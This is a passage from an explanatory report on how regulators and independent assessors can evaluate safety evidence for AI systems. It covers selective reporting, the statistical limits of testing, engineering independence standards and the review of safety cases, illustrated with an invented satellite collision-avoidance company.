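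A developer can also be selective about what it reports without running extra tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for AI tests on chemical and biological risks, describes companies that report results only for models with safeguards switched on. Those results understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how safety results change when developers wrap a model in additional software, and found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

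It is not known how often developers of safety-critical AI report evidence selectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information about the most capable AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

### Why silence might count against the developer

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) offers a good reply to all this from economics. In its example, a seller of boxed apples may keep quiet but may not lie. Each box holds up to 100 apples. If a box is labelled "at least six", buyers should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If it has no label, they should assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

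*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion for a wider class of situations, and one of its examples was a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. Economists call the process "unravelling". As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains, the firm with the best news discloses it, so silence implies that a firm's news is not the best. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

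If the regulator knows that the developer ran five campaigns and can verify any result, it can correct for selective reporting without commissioning new tests. The developer will submit every pass it has, because each one raises the probability that its system is safe, up to 99.96% with five passes. If it submits only one, the regulator can infer that the other four campaigns failed and should put the probability that the system is safe at 0.007%.

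But this depends on the regulator knowing that there were five campaigns. Milgrom says that full disclosure follows only if the decision-maker can detect withholding, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modelling a salesman when nobody can check how many facts he knows, but did not explore that problem. AI developers are often in the same position as this salesman, because a simulated campaign may leave no trace outside the company. A developer that ran one campaign and passed it submits the same dossier as one that ran five, passed one and reported only that one. If the regulator distrusts both, it penalises the honest developer, which cannot prove that it reported everything.

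Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer, expecting this, lowers their estimate of the product. The buyer is not misled, but learns less than they would from all the facts. In the example, 0.60 is the estimate such a buyer would reach from one result out of five, and a small regulator facing a safety case of several thousand pages may do no better.

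The reply has other weak points:

- **People are too trusting.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran the game with real participants. Those with bad news tended to withhold it, and many of those on the receiving end weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators of rare accidents get very little feedback.
- **The developer may not know.** Grossman assumed that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. A company that suspects a weakness can avoid testing for it, and then it has nothing to hide.
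- **Silence can be innocent.** Grossman's seller discloses at no cost, but Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.
- **The developer may not know what the audience wants.** CLS Blue Sky Blog describes this as a case in which firms may prefer silence. Evidence that a satellite system moves out of the way very readily might please a safety regulator but worry neighbouring operators, who would have to keep recalculating their own risks.

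### Registering tests in advance

Medicine's remedy is to register tests before anyone knows the results. Under the same rule, a developer would file a plan with the regulator stating which version it will test, on which cases, how it will score them and what counts as a pass. It would then report every registered campaign, including those it failed or abandoned. A pass in the only registered campaign is worth 0.83 again, and if there are five registered campaigns, the regulator knows which row of the table applies. The unravelling argument also holds again, because the regulator can see when a result is missing.

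*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls advance registration of test plans "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though it cites work showing that the practice is feasible for computational research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI tests, includes an item on whether the designers published a verifiable plan before they built the test, with rules for selecting and excluding tasks. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions.

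A developer can get around registration by rehearsing in private and registering the campaign only once it knows that the system will pass. The best protection is to test on cases that nobody has seen. For example, the invented satellite company could register a campaign on all the conjunctions of the next six months, since it could not rehearse for warnings it had no way to predict. The system would recommend manoeuvres, and human analysts would still make the decisions.

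The regulator also has to decide in advance which cases the company may exclude, because deleting a few records can hide rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in 5,000 encounters. In 30,000 encounters it will fail about six times. If the company discards those six records as sensor errors, it will report no failures after removing only 0.02% of its data.

### Thirty thousand encounters without a failure

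Even when reporting is complete and honest, the number of encounters tested limits what developers and outside assessors can show. Suppose the regulator wants evidence that the satellite system chooses a dangerous manoeuvre in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. A system that fails exactly that often gets through *n* encounters safely with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 29,956. About 30,000 encounters without failure therefore rule out a rate of one in 10,000 or worse at 95% confidence, meaning that a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing that result. If the system fails once during testing, the same confidence requires about 47,000 encounters.

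Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of clean trials needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to show that 299 clean trials are enough for a rate of one in 100. Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight sets of tests for AI models and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

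Even if the system handled all 2,000 of the company's replayed conjunctions correctly, the results could not support a claim that it fails less often than about once in 670 cases. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, and the fleet, at 16,000 manoeuvres a year, would need almost two years to accumulate that many real ones. Even at that rate, the system would make one or two dangerous choices a year, though most of them wouldn't end in a collision.

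Computing time is not the obstacle. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second and 1.32 years for one that makes a single decision a day. They added that slow systems usually take longer to test per decision, and that someone must also work out whether each answer was right. Each of the invented company's satellites manoeuvres only about once every 11 days, so its system is at the low end of this range. At a minute per replay, one computer could replay 30,000 encounters in three weeks.

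The company lacks 30,000 encounters that resemble the ones its satellites will face. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. Simulated encounters can make up the shortfall only if the simulator is realistic, and past encounters from when the Sun was quiet are weak evidence about encounters during a solar storm.

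Updates make the shortage worse because each new version needs new evidence. If the company retrained its system every three months, each version would have about 4,000 encounters, enough to support a rate of about one in 1,300. Data from earlier versions would provide some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the versions are, and there is no accepted measure of that.

Hiring an independent assessor doesn't create more data. If only 2,000 suitable encounters exist, the assessor has the same 2,000 as the developer and faces the same statistical limits. The assessor is still valuable because it can refuse to sign a claim that the data don't support. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining different kinds of evidence, such as a clean test record and a good development process, and concluded that this helps only modestly.

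Harder tests are a more promising way to get more out of limited data. Kaur considers a test campaign that provokes a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One clean run of it provides as much information as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. These rates are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign would require trying it on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. Still, for rare failures, it makes more sense to develop tests that unsafe systems are likely to fail than to run more routine ones.

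### What the developer does better

The developer is often best placed to design such tests because its engineers know where the system is weak. This advantage can be large enough to offset the harm from selection. Suppose an outsider's campaign passes 20% of unsafe systems, as before, while the developer's better-designed one passes only 5%. If the developer runs one campaign and reports it whatever the result, a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.95. If it runs five and submits the best, a pass raises the probability to only 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 from one unselected pass in the outsider's campaign. A regulator that ignored the developer's tests because of possible selection would therefore lose good evidence, whereas registration could restore the probability to 0.95.

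The developer also has better access to data and design records, but this advantage is partly the result of its own choices, since it can share most of them with an assessor if it wants to or has to. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI currently rely on public information, and developers that grant more access can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

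Outside assessors would find it harder to match the developer's speed. A developer can retest within hours of an update, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an outside audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. If an assessor took four months to examine a version of the invented company's software that was used for only three, its report would always describe a version no longer in use. The developer probably has to do the routine retesting, while outsiders check that it does so and reports every result.

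Companies with a long record of safe products sometimes argue that the record should count as evidence, and it should, up to a point. Under a simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, a method that has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. The remaining one in 12 chance of failure is far too high for a safety-critical system. The model also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which may not be true of a company's first machine-learning system.

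Finally, the developer is usually liable for the damage its system causes. Grossman showed how liability can substitute for evidence that nobody can check. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who knows that the car is good can afford to promise full compensation if it does. If the seller offers less, buyers should suspect that the car is badly built. By the same reasoning, a regulator could learn something from a satellite company's refusal to accept full liability for collisions its system caused. But a promise of full compensation is worth less if the company might be unable to pay. Debris from one collision could destroy other operators' satellites for years, and a company that would go bankrupt after the first few claims has little to lose from later ones. Compulsory insurance would help, provided that the insurer could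 see all the test results when it set the premium.

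## What makes an assessor independent?

A regulator that wants all five test campaigns reviewed, not only the best one, has to decide whom to trust to do it. In *Independence and Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman defines independence with driverless taxis in mind. He considers a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement.

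Koopman illustrates the problem of incentives with an imagined assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time, and threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation if they refuse. Koopman adds that in real life a small fraction of this pressure would probably be enough to sway an assessor. Less visible incentives can have the same effect without anyone asking for approval. For example, the assessor may hold stock options worth a few million dollars that become worthless if the launch is late, or may be a close friend of the person whose work is under review.

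An assessor with an incentive to reject systems also fails to meet the definition. If the public would blame an assessor for a crash but nobody would blame them for a delay, they have a reason to reject systems that are safe enough. Someone has to pay every professional assessor, so the definition depends heavily on the word "substantive", which Koopman doesn't quantify.

Competence is part of independence, because a reviewer who can't follow the technical argument has to take the developer's word for it. A company that mainly wants approval has a reason to choose such a reviewer. Koopman gives the example of a review board whose members know operations and system safety well but have only a shallow knowledge of machine learning. Not every member needs every skill, as long as the team covers all of them.

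*Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, explains that gaps in coverage matter because the most serious failings tend to be in areas that a project hasn't addressed at all, and because people working outside their own field often don't realise what they don't know. At the invented satellite company, an expert in orbital mechanics might check every manoeuvre calculation but never ask which warnings the company had deleted from the training data.

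There is no settled list of what an AI assessor should know. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how, and how far, to apply these requirements.

### How standards grade independence

Most engineering standards specify how separate the assessor must be from the people who did the work, rather than requiring a direct judgment of incentives. They usually require more separation when a failure would be more dangerous.

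ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has four levels:

- **I0:** the check is only recommended, but if it takes place, someone other than the author of the work must do it.
- **I1:** the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** the checker must come from outside the team that did the work.
- **I3:** the checker must come from outside the department that did the work.

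The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that the required level of independence depends on the hazard. In the most dangerous of the standard's four hazard classes, the overall safety assessment needs I3. But even an I3 assessor can be an employee of the carmaker. Koopman objects that these levels don't account for problems at the top of the company. If the board will dismiss the chief executive for missing a launch date, a reviewer in another department still works for someone who badly needs the product approved.

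IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which allows about a tenth of the dangerous failures of the level below. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a company that sells these assessments, reproduces the rules on who may carry them out:

| Safety integrity level | Minimum | Stricter option, depending on circumstances |
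|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | None |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | None |

The stricter option applies when the developer has little experience of similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. A learned system for steering satellites would meet most of these conditions, so at SIL 3 it would need an independent organisation. But for early work such as hazard analysis, the standard sets the grade of independence by how many people a failure could injure or kill. A collision between two uncrewed satellites would therefore rank near the bottom, regardless of how much debris it left.

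An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company as the developers. The automation firm Omron points to a note in the standard that allows this if the in-house body has the skills and is separate from the developers in its management and other resources. But a small company may have to hire an outside firm to find even one independent person.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) closed voting on a new edition on 13 November, and The 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The contents page of the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists separate independence tables for verification (checking the output of each stage), validation (checking the finished system against its requirements), and audit and assessment. The people who check a design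 as it develops will therefore also need a minimum level of independence from it.

The standard ISO/IEC 17020 classifies inspection bodies, the organisations that do the checking. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016), a checklist from an American accreditation body, lists the three types in the 2012 edition. Type A is a third party. Type B is a separate unit of an organisation that designs, makes or uses the items it inspects, and it works only for that organisation. Type C also belongs to such an organisation, but need not be a separate unit and may inspect for others.

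A type A inspection body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect. According to *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from ILAC, the world association of accreditation bodies, safeguards can't make up for breaking this rule. ILAC also warns that type A status removes only some threats to objectivity. Inspection bodies of every type must identify and address the rest, and in-house inspectors have the same duty to be impartial as outside ones.

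A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out in March 2026. It merges types B and C into a single "non-A" type, which European Accreditation says reduces ambiguity. But a regulator can no longer tell from the label whether the inspectors form a separate unit or sit among the designers. According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, a non-A body must keep inspection responsibilities apart from other work and must stop people from inspecting items they designed or made, unless the inspection scheme's rules explicitly allow such inspections. Both sets of labels will remain in use for some time because accreditations under the old edition are valid until 27 March 2029, according to UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026).

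IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, instead distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where practical.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's permission.
- **Financial:** someone other than the developer controls the budget.

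An assessor can have two of these without the third. For example, a firm hired by the hypothetical satellite company might bring its own simulator and choose its own tests, but have to stop halfway because the company cancelled the contract.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, comes closest to addressing incentives directly. According to Koopman, assessors must disclose any potential conflicts of interest and why they are considered competent. They can't have worked on the engineering, and their chain of management must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. If lives depend on the product, an outside body must also accredit their independence.

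### Independence, competence, access and authority

An assessor can be fully independent and still achieve very little. Competence, access to the evidence and the authority to block a release are separate advantages, and an assessor can have any one of the four without the others. Around the invented satellite company, for instance, one might find:

- a consumer group with no stake in the decision, but also no satellite experts, no access to the test records and no official role (independence only);
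- a former chief engineer of a rival company who still owns shares in it and has seen only the press release (competence only);
- a newly hired junior tester who can open every file but holds stock options and can't yet judge what the files mean (access only);
- a minister who signs the licence, wants the jobs and hasn't read the technical file (authority only).

Koopman wouldn't call the consumer group's review independent, because the group lacks competence. ISO/IEC 17020 has separate requirements for independence and competence, and ILAC notes that the competence requirements are the same for type A and type C inspection bodies. Separating the two seems more useful to a regulator, because a conflict of interest calls for a different assessor, while a gap in knowledge may only call for an extra one.

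If a developer withholds evidence, an assessor can mark it down or make a best guess. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that a best guess rewards developers that have something to hide, while marking them down makes it easy for them to dismiss the assessor as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. The choice is easier for safety approvals because the developer has to show that its system is safe. If it withholds the evidence for a claim, the assessor should report that the developer hasn't shown the claim to be true.

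Assessors often have no power to block anything. Under IEC 61508 and its sister standard for the process industries, they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, according to The 61508 Association. Koopman would ask whether anyone writes the opinion down, and whether a negative one stops the release, leads to a list of required fixes or can be ignored by managers. He favours making a positive assessment a condition of release, because managers who want to meet their deadline then have to make the system pass. But that also gives them a stronger reason to pressure the assessor, so the assessor's job and budget need more protection as the power to stop a release grows.

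### The case for in-house assessment

An in-house safety department is not independent under a strict reading of Koopman's definition, because its staff depend on the company for their salaries and careers. But they have the advantages of having watched the design develop and knowing which engineer to ask about an odd result. At the invented satellite company, they would probably know about all five test campaigns, while an outsider would learn of the other four only if someone mentioned them.

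In-house assessors can also step in earlier, because outsiders have to wait for the company to invite them. The 61508 Association cites a study by Britain's safety regulator in which specification errors caused almost half of serious incidents. An assessor who first sees the system just before launch can still find such an error, but by then the company has built the system to a faulty specification. The association says that assessing late saves no work and only makes the findings more expensive to act on.

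In-house assessment also tends to cost less, because the company doesn't have to negotiate confidentiality terms or pay outside assessors to learn how the system works. If it retrains the system every three months, it makes some of these savings each time.

A company can reduce the conflict of interest by having its in-house assessment team report to the board instead of the head of engineering, and by keeping the team's pay separate from launch dates and the share price. It can't remove the conflict, because the board also wants the product to launch. The team is therefore more convincing when it reports a fault than when it reports none. If a system's failure could do irreversible harm, an outside assessment can usefully start from the team's work, but that work is a poor substitute for it.

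### Outsiders who may not be independent

An outside consultant who helped design a system is not independent when assessing it, because they are judging their own work. Koopman says that an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses its independence if it does both. ILAC also treats design consultancy as a conflict for inspectors. PJLA tells its own assessors not to recommend specific solutions to the faults they find, because that would be a conflict of interest.

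This is hard to reconcile with the 61508 Association's view that assessment should be constructive and collaborative. A workable rule is that assessors may explain what is wrong and why, but mustn't design the fix. An assessor could tell the satellite company that its simulator underestimates position errors. If the assessor supplied a better error model, someone else would have to assess it.

Letting the applicant choose its assessor can weaken the evidence, even if the assessor is honest, competent and has no other ties to the applicant. If the applicant can privately sound out five such assessors and hire the most encouraging one, the approval has the same weakness as a report of only the best of five test campaigns. The applicant should have to disclose every assessor it approached, much as it should have to disclose every test campaign it ran.

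Groves and colleagues call assessors "third parties" only if they have no contract with the company under review, and "second parties" if they do. This usage is stricter than NIST's, and it makes most of Europe's notified bodies second parties.

A firm that gets most of its income from one developer has a strong reason to keep that developer happy. ISO/IEC 17020 sets no limit on the share of income that may come from one client, but it requires inspection bodies to watch for threats to their impartiality, including financial ones, and show how they deal with them. The international ethics code for financial auditors does set a threshold, requiring extra safeguards when one major client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running.

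A client's share of a firm's revenue can understate how much the firm's assessors depend on that client. A reader of Shlegeris's post gave the example of Enron, which provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue but was the biggest client of the office that audited it. It therefore makes sense to consider how losing a client would affect the individual assessor as well as the firm. Shlegeris says that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with AI developers, which leaves it freer to criticise them than a firm that depends on their contracts.

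A rival developer may understand the system better than anyone else, but it gains if the applicant fails. It could also have a reason to be lenient if it expects to submit a similar system next year and wants an easy precedent. The new ISO/IEC 17020 rules out rivals as type A bodies because it also bars those involved with "similar competitive items". In a small industry, this may exclude nearly everyone who is competent. ILAC suggested type C bodies for sectors where most potential inspectors are already involved with the items.

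Rivals can also look for faults without deciding whether the system is safe. If another satellite operator finds an encounter in which the system steers towards a collision, anyone with the simulator can rerun it, so the operator's motives don't affect the result. Those motives matter a great deal, though, if the operator offers an overall opinion that the system is unsafe.

An assessor who sees only the developer's test data may meet Koopman's definition in full, but lacks some of the technical independence that IEEE 1012 describes. Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. An analyst can do good work on the developer's data, as long as someone has checked where the data came from. IEEE 1012 similarly requires checkers who have to use the developer's tools to test them first. In the satellite company's case,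 the checkers would run the simulator on past encounters for which precise tracking later showed how close the two objects came.

A state agency doesn't need the developer's fees, but it can still have an incentive to approve if its job includes helping the industry grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American space launches, still has a legal duty to promote commercial ones. The type A rules don't list promotion among the forbidden activities, although NATA includes regulators among the parties a type A body must be independent of.

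The usual remedy is to assign promotion and safety to separate agencies under separate ministers. This may not be enough in a small country with a single satellite operator, where every minister wants that operator to succeed. Such a country could ask a foreign agency to do the assessment, preferably one from a country with no competing operator.

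## What does an independent assessor do with a developer's safety case?

An independent assessor has to work through the safety case and reach an opinion on it. NASA has long done this for software through its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, which it set up after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), reviewers found two years after the accident that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified and validated it, and they recommended giving that work to a separate body.

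The European counterpart, independent software verification and validation (ISVV), works in much the same way. European space standards require it for the most critical software. The assessors analyse the requirements, design and code, then run their own tests.

### Agreeing on the scope

The assessor and the developer first agree in writing on what the assessor will examine, how thoroughly, and by what criteria. Under NASA's requirement *SWE-141* and its detailed guidance, the assessors base this plan on their own view of the risks, negotiate it with the project, and update it as they learn more. They have to find out whether the software will do what it should and nothing it shouldn't, and how it will behave when something else fails.

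Assessors rarely have time to check everything. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) describes how the shuttle's assessors covered 15 software functions in 1988 but only six from 1992. For each change they assessed, they examined the requirements, the risks and the likely effects on the rest of the system, and for some they also analysed the code and the developer's tests. The depth of analysis depended on the budget as well as on how critical and risky the change was, so an assessor's report should list what the assessor left out and why.

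A learned component needs an especially precise statement of its operating conditions, because its behaviour is hard to predict outside the conditions it was trained on. The invented satellite company might ask for approval for altitudes of 500 to 600 kilometres, warnings that arrive at least six hours before closest approach, and solar activity below a stated level. Each limit has to be something the company can measure during operations. A limit of "normal space weather" would be too vague for anyone to tell when a satellite had left it.

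### Looking for hazards that the company missed

The assessor then checks whether the company's list of hazards is complete. Ideally, the assessor drafts a separate list before reading the company's, because reading a plausible list makes it harder to think of hazards it omits.

Past projects are a good place to start looking for hazards. NASA (2026) used generative AI to extract every hazard with a software element from a database covering several of its programmes, including the Orion spacecraft and the SLS rocket, and found that the same types of software hazard kept recurring. An assessor can also go through each output of the system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI may need extra questions, such as what happens if an output "is a lie".

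Neither method reliably identifies hazards that arise between systems that are all working correctly. Suppose the hypothetical company lists thruster failures, late warnings and corrupted data. An assessor who also considers the other satellite might notice that its operator could have an automatic system too, and that both satellites might dodge in the same direction. Older hazard lists are unlikely to include this because they date from when people made these decisions and could phone each other.

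Safety measures can also create hazards. If the company's system hands decisions to human analysts whenever a solar storm upsets its predictions, it may do so for hundreds of satellites on the same night. The analysts would then face the workload that the company bought the system to remove, probably with fewer staff than before.

### Following claims to their evidence

For conventional software, NASA's assessors trace each known hazard to a requirement, and each requirement through the design and code to a test. Nobody can read a learned model's weights to trace a requirement through them, so the assessor has to examine the data instead, checking where each dataset came from, who labelled it, which conditions it covers and what the developer removed.

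An assessor can find serious gaps by comparing the developer's documents, without running any software. For example, the satellite company claims that its system responds safely to warnings that arrive six hours before closest approach, and its safety case cites the 2,000 replayed conjunctions as evidence. But the test report shows that every replay began at least 24 hours before closest approach, so the company has no evidence that the system handles late warnings safely, and these leave the least time to correct a mistake.

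Assessors usually check a sample of the records, which tends to catch common faults but miss rare ones. Suppose the company discarded 600 warnings as sensor errors, and the assessor checks 60 of them at random. If the company was wrong about 30 of the 600, the assessor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 30. If it was wrong about only three, the chance is 27%. The assessor should therefore read all 600 discarded warnings and sample from the many more warnings that the company kept.

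### Interviewing the staff

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment method that relies heavily on interviews, which can uncover problems that nobody wrote down. The assessor identifies the people who lead, design, build, deploy, use or are affected by a system, and interviews them about the stages they know. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades both the process and the results at each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge it.

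The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people after the firm had retired the tool. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing when they interviewed seven people there. They learned that the firm had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system and had lost knowledge along the way.

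The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method. Most thought it was sound, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

The trial tested the interviews but not the assessment of results, because the team collected no data, model results or documents from either system. By the method's own standards, an assessor without that evidence would probably have to give the lowest grade. The team found the experts through its own contacts and their referrals, and PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of its funding. The study is reasonable evidence that interviews reveal management problems and lost knowledge, but it can't show whether the method would find a dangerous fault.

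The method also gives equal weight to all its categories, which suits a general review of good practice better than a safety assessment, where excellent documentation can't make up for a manoeuvre that causes a collision. For the satellite company, the most useful interviews might be with the night-shift analysts, who could describe recommendations they would have refused. The assessor should also ask several engineers separately how many test campaigns they ran.

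### Watching tests and running new ones

An assessor who witnesses the developer's tests can confirm that its staff follow the procedure and record every result. The assessor must also confirm that the version under test is the one that will fly, including the model's weights and the thresholds at which it acts. It helps if the assessor chooses some of the test cases on the day.

On the shuttle, the assessors mostly reviewed the developer's tests and seldom ran their own. That is risky for a learned system because, as Locherer and colleagues point out, a model could memorise a fixed catalogue of tests. For example, one standard check for machine sensors is whether they detect a black cylinder, and a model could learn to recognise that cylinder while still being poor at detecting people. The researchers suggest that the certifying body either create its own representative data, which the developer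 hasn't seen, or closely supervise the project during development.

The assessor of the satellite system would put most of this effort into rare cases, such as solar storms, two warnings at once, or another satellite that moves unexpectedly. Testing can't feasibly prove that a failure is extremely rare, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but a few well-chosen tests can disprove such a claim.

Suppose the company trained its system in a simulator that sets the combined uncertainty in the two objects' positions at 150 metres. The system learned to save fuel by moving each satellite just far enough to bring the collision probability below the company's limit of one in a million. The safety case cites a calibration report for the 150-metre figure, and all the calculations are correct.

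The assessor builds a separate simulator and compares past predictions with precise tracking data. In disturbed solar conditions, the uncertainty turns out to be nearer 300 metres. For a brief encounter, a common approximation for the collision probability is *p* ≈ (*R*² ÷ 2*σ*²) × e^(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²). Here *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *d* is the predicted distance between them at closest approach, and *σ* is the position uncertainty, assumed equal in every direction across the path of the encounter. If *R* is 10 metres and the manoeuvre leaves a distance of 600 metres:

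- At *σ* = 150 metres, *p* is about 0.00000075, or one in 1.3 million.
- At *σ* = 300 metres, *p* is about 0.000075, or one in 13,000.

Doubling the uncertainty makes a collision about 100 times more likely. If all of the fleet's 16,000 manoeuvres a year carried that higher risk, the company should expect slightly more than one collision a year, instead of one every 84 years. A document review would have found nothing wrong because the documents agreed with each other, and rerunning the company's simulator would have repeated the mistake.

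A conventional guard around the learned system will approve the same dangerous manoeuvres if it also uses the 150-metre figure. A good way to test a guard is to replace the learned system with a deliberately bad one and count how many of its dangerous choices the guard approves. The assessor must use realistic position errors when deciding which choices are dangerous. A guard that rejects too many safe manoeuvres is also a problem, since a satellite that stays in its current orbit may be hit.

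### From findings to an opinion

The assessor logs each finding with its severity and what the company must show before the assessor will close it. For the satellite system, the log might include:

| Finding | Severity | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator and guard underestimate position errors in disturbed solar conditions | Critical | Correct error estimates in both, and a full set of new tests |
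| No replay covers warnings less than 24 hours ahead | Major | Test results for late warnings, or a procedure that sends them to analysts |
| Three discarded warnings were genuine | Major | New scores that include all three, and a rule for future exclusions |
| The operating manual describes an old version of the control screen | Minor | A corrected manual before staff training begins |

NASA requires its assessors to track defects and make sure the project deals with them. Zelkowitz and Rus report that some suspected problems on the shuttle turned out not to be errors. The developer had to fix serious errors immediately. Nearly half of the suspected problems became change requests for later versions, because they didn't threaten the safety of the next mission. Some proposed changes stayed open for more than 3,000 days. This was partly deliberate, since any change to working software could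 introduce new errors.

This caution is harder to apply to learned systems, because retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another. The assessor therefore has to repeat the whole set of tests with new cases, because the developer has seen the old ones.

The final opinion should state what the assessor accepts, under which conditions and for how long. For the satellite company, the assessor might accept automatic manoeuvres at 500 to 600 kilometres if warnings arrive at least 24 hours ahead and solar activity stays below the agreed level. The opinion could expire after 12 months. Assessors of frontier AI are developing assurance levels that also show how much confidence to place in an opinion.

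Some changes should reopen the assessment sooner. NASA's assessors examine whether an update could affect other parts of the system. In the satellite case, retraining, a new source of tracking data, a change to the guard or a move to a different altitude would reopen at least part of the assessment. A new colour scheme for the control screen probably wouldn't, unless it made warnings harder to see.

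The company can also monitor whether its claims remain true. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person-detection system that raises an alert if it misses someone in more than five successive images. The satellite company could check how often later tracking puts an object outside its predicted range. If the company claimed 95% of objects would fall inside that range and only 80% did, it would have to stop relying on the claim, even if no satellite had come close to a collision.

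### Arguing the opposite case

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer known for her work on hazard analysis, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will collect supporting evidence and may stop when they have enough. A reviewer who follows their argument step by step can easily adopt their assumptions. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

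This objection applies to some of the newer proposals for AI. Locherer and colleagues recommend an "efficient assurance argument", which an assessor could check one claim at a time without having to test the complete system. They compare its features with the requirements of EU machinery and AI law and find a large overlap. But they didn't build such an argument for a real product or ask a notified body to assess one, and they warn that smaller companies may struggle with the cost. An easy-to-follow argument saves the assessor time but may make a missing hazard harder to notice. An assessor who checks each claim separately could also miss a fault that affects several of them, such as the position error shared by the satellite system and its guard.

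A common reply to Leveson is that assessors should argue that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to undergo "dialectical examination", in which people test an argument against counter-arguments. For the satellite company, the assessor might start from the claim that the system will cause a collision within two years and look for the easiest way that could happen. For example, a solar storm might make the position estimates worse, the guard might accept a manoeuvre that leaves too little distance, and the analysts might be too busy to notice. The company then has to show with evidence at which step this sequence would stop.

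This is a good answer to much of the objection, and a written safety case helps because it gives the critic specific claims to attack. But a critic who works only from the company's documents may miss the same hazards the company missed. The assessor should start the opposing case before reading the company's argument, and needs enough time and access to test it. Otherwise the opposing case could become another section of the safety case, written to show that someone had considered the objections.

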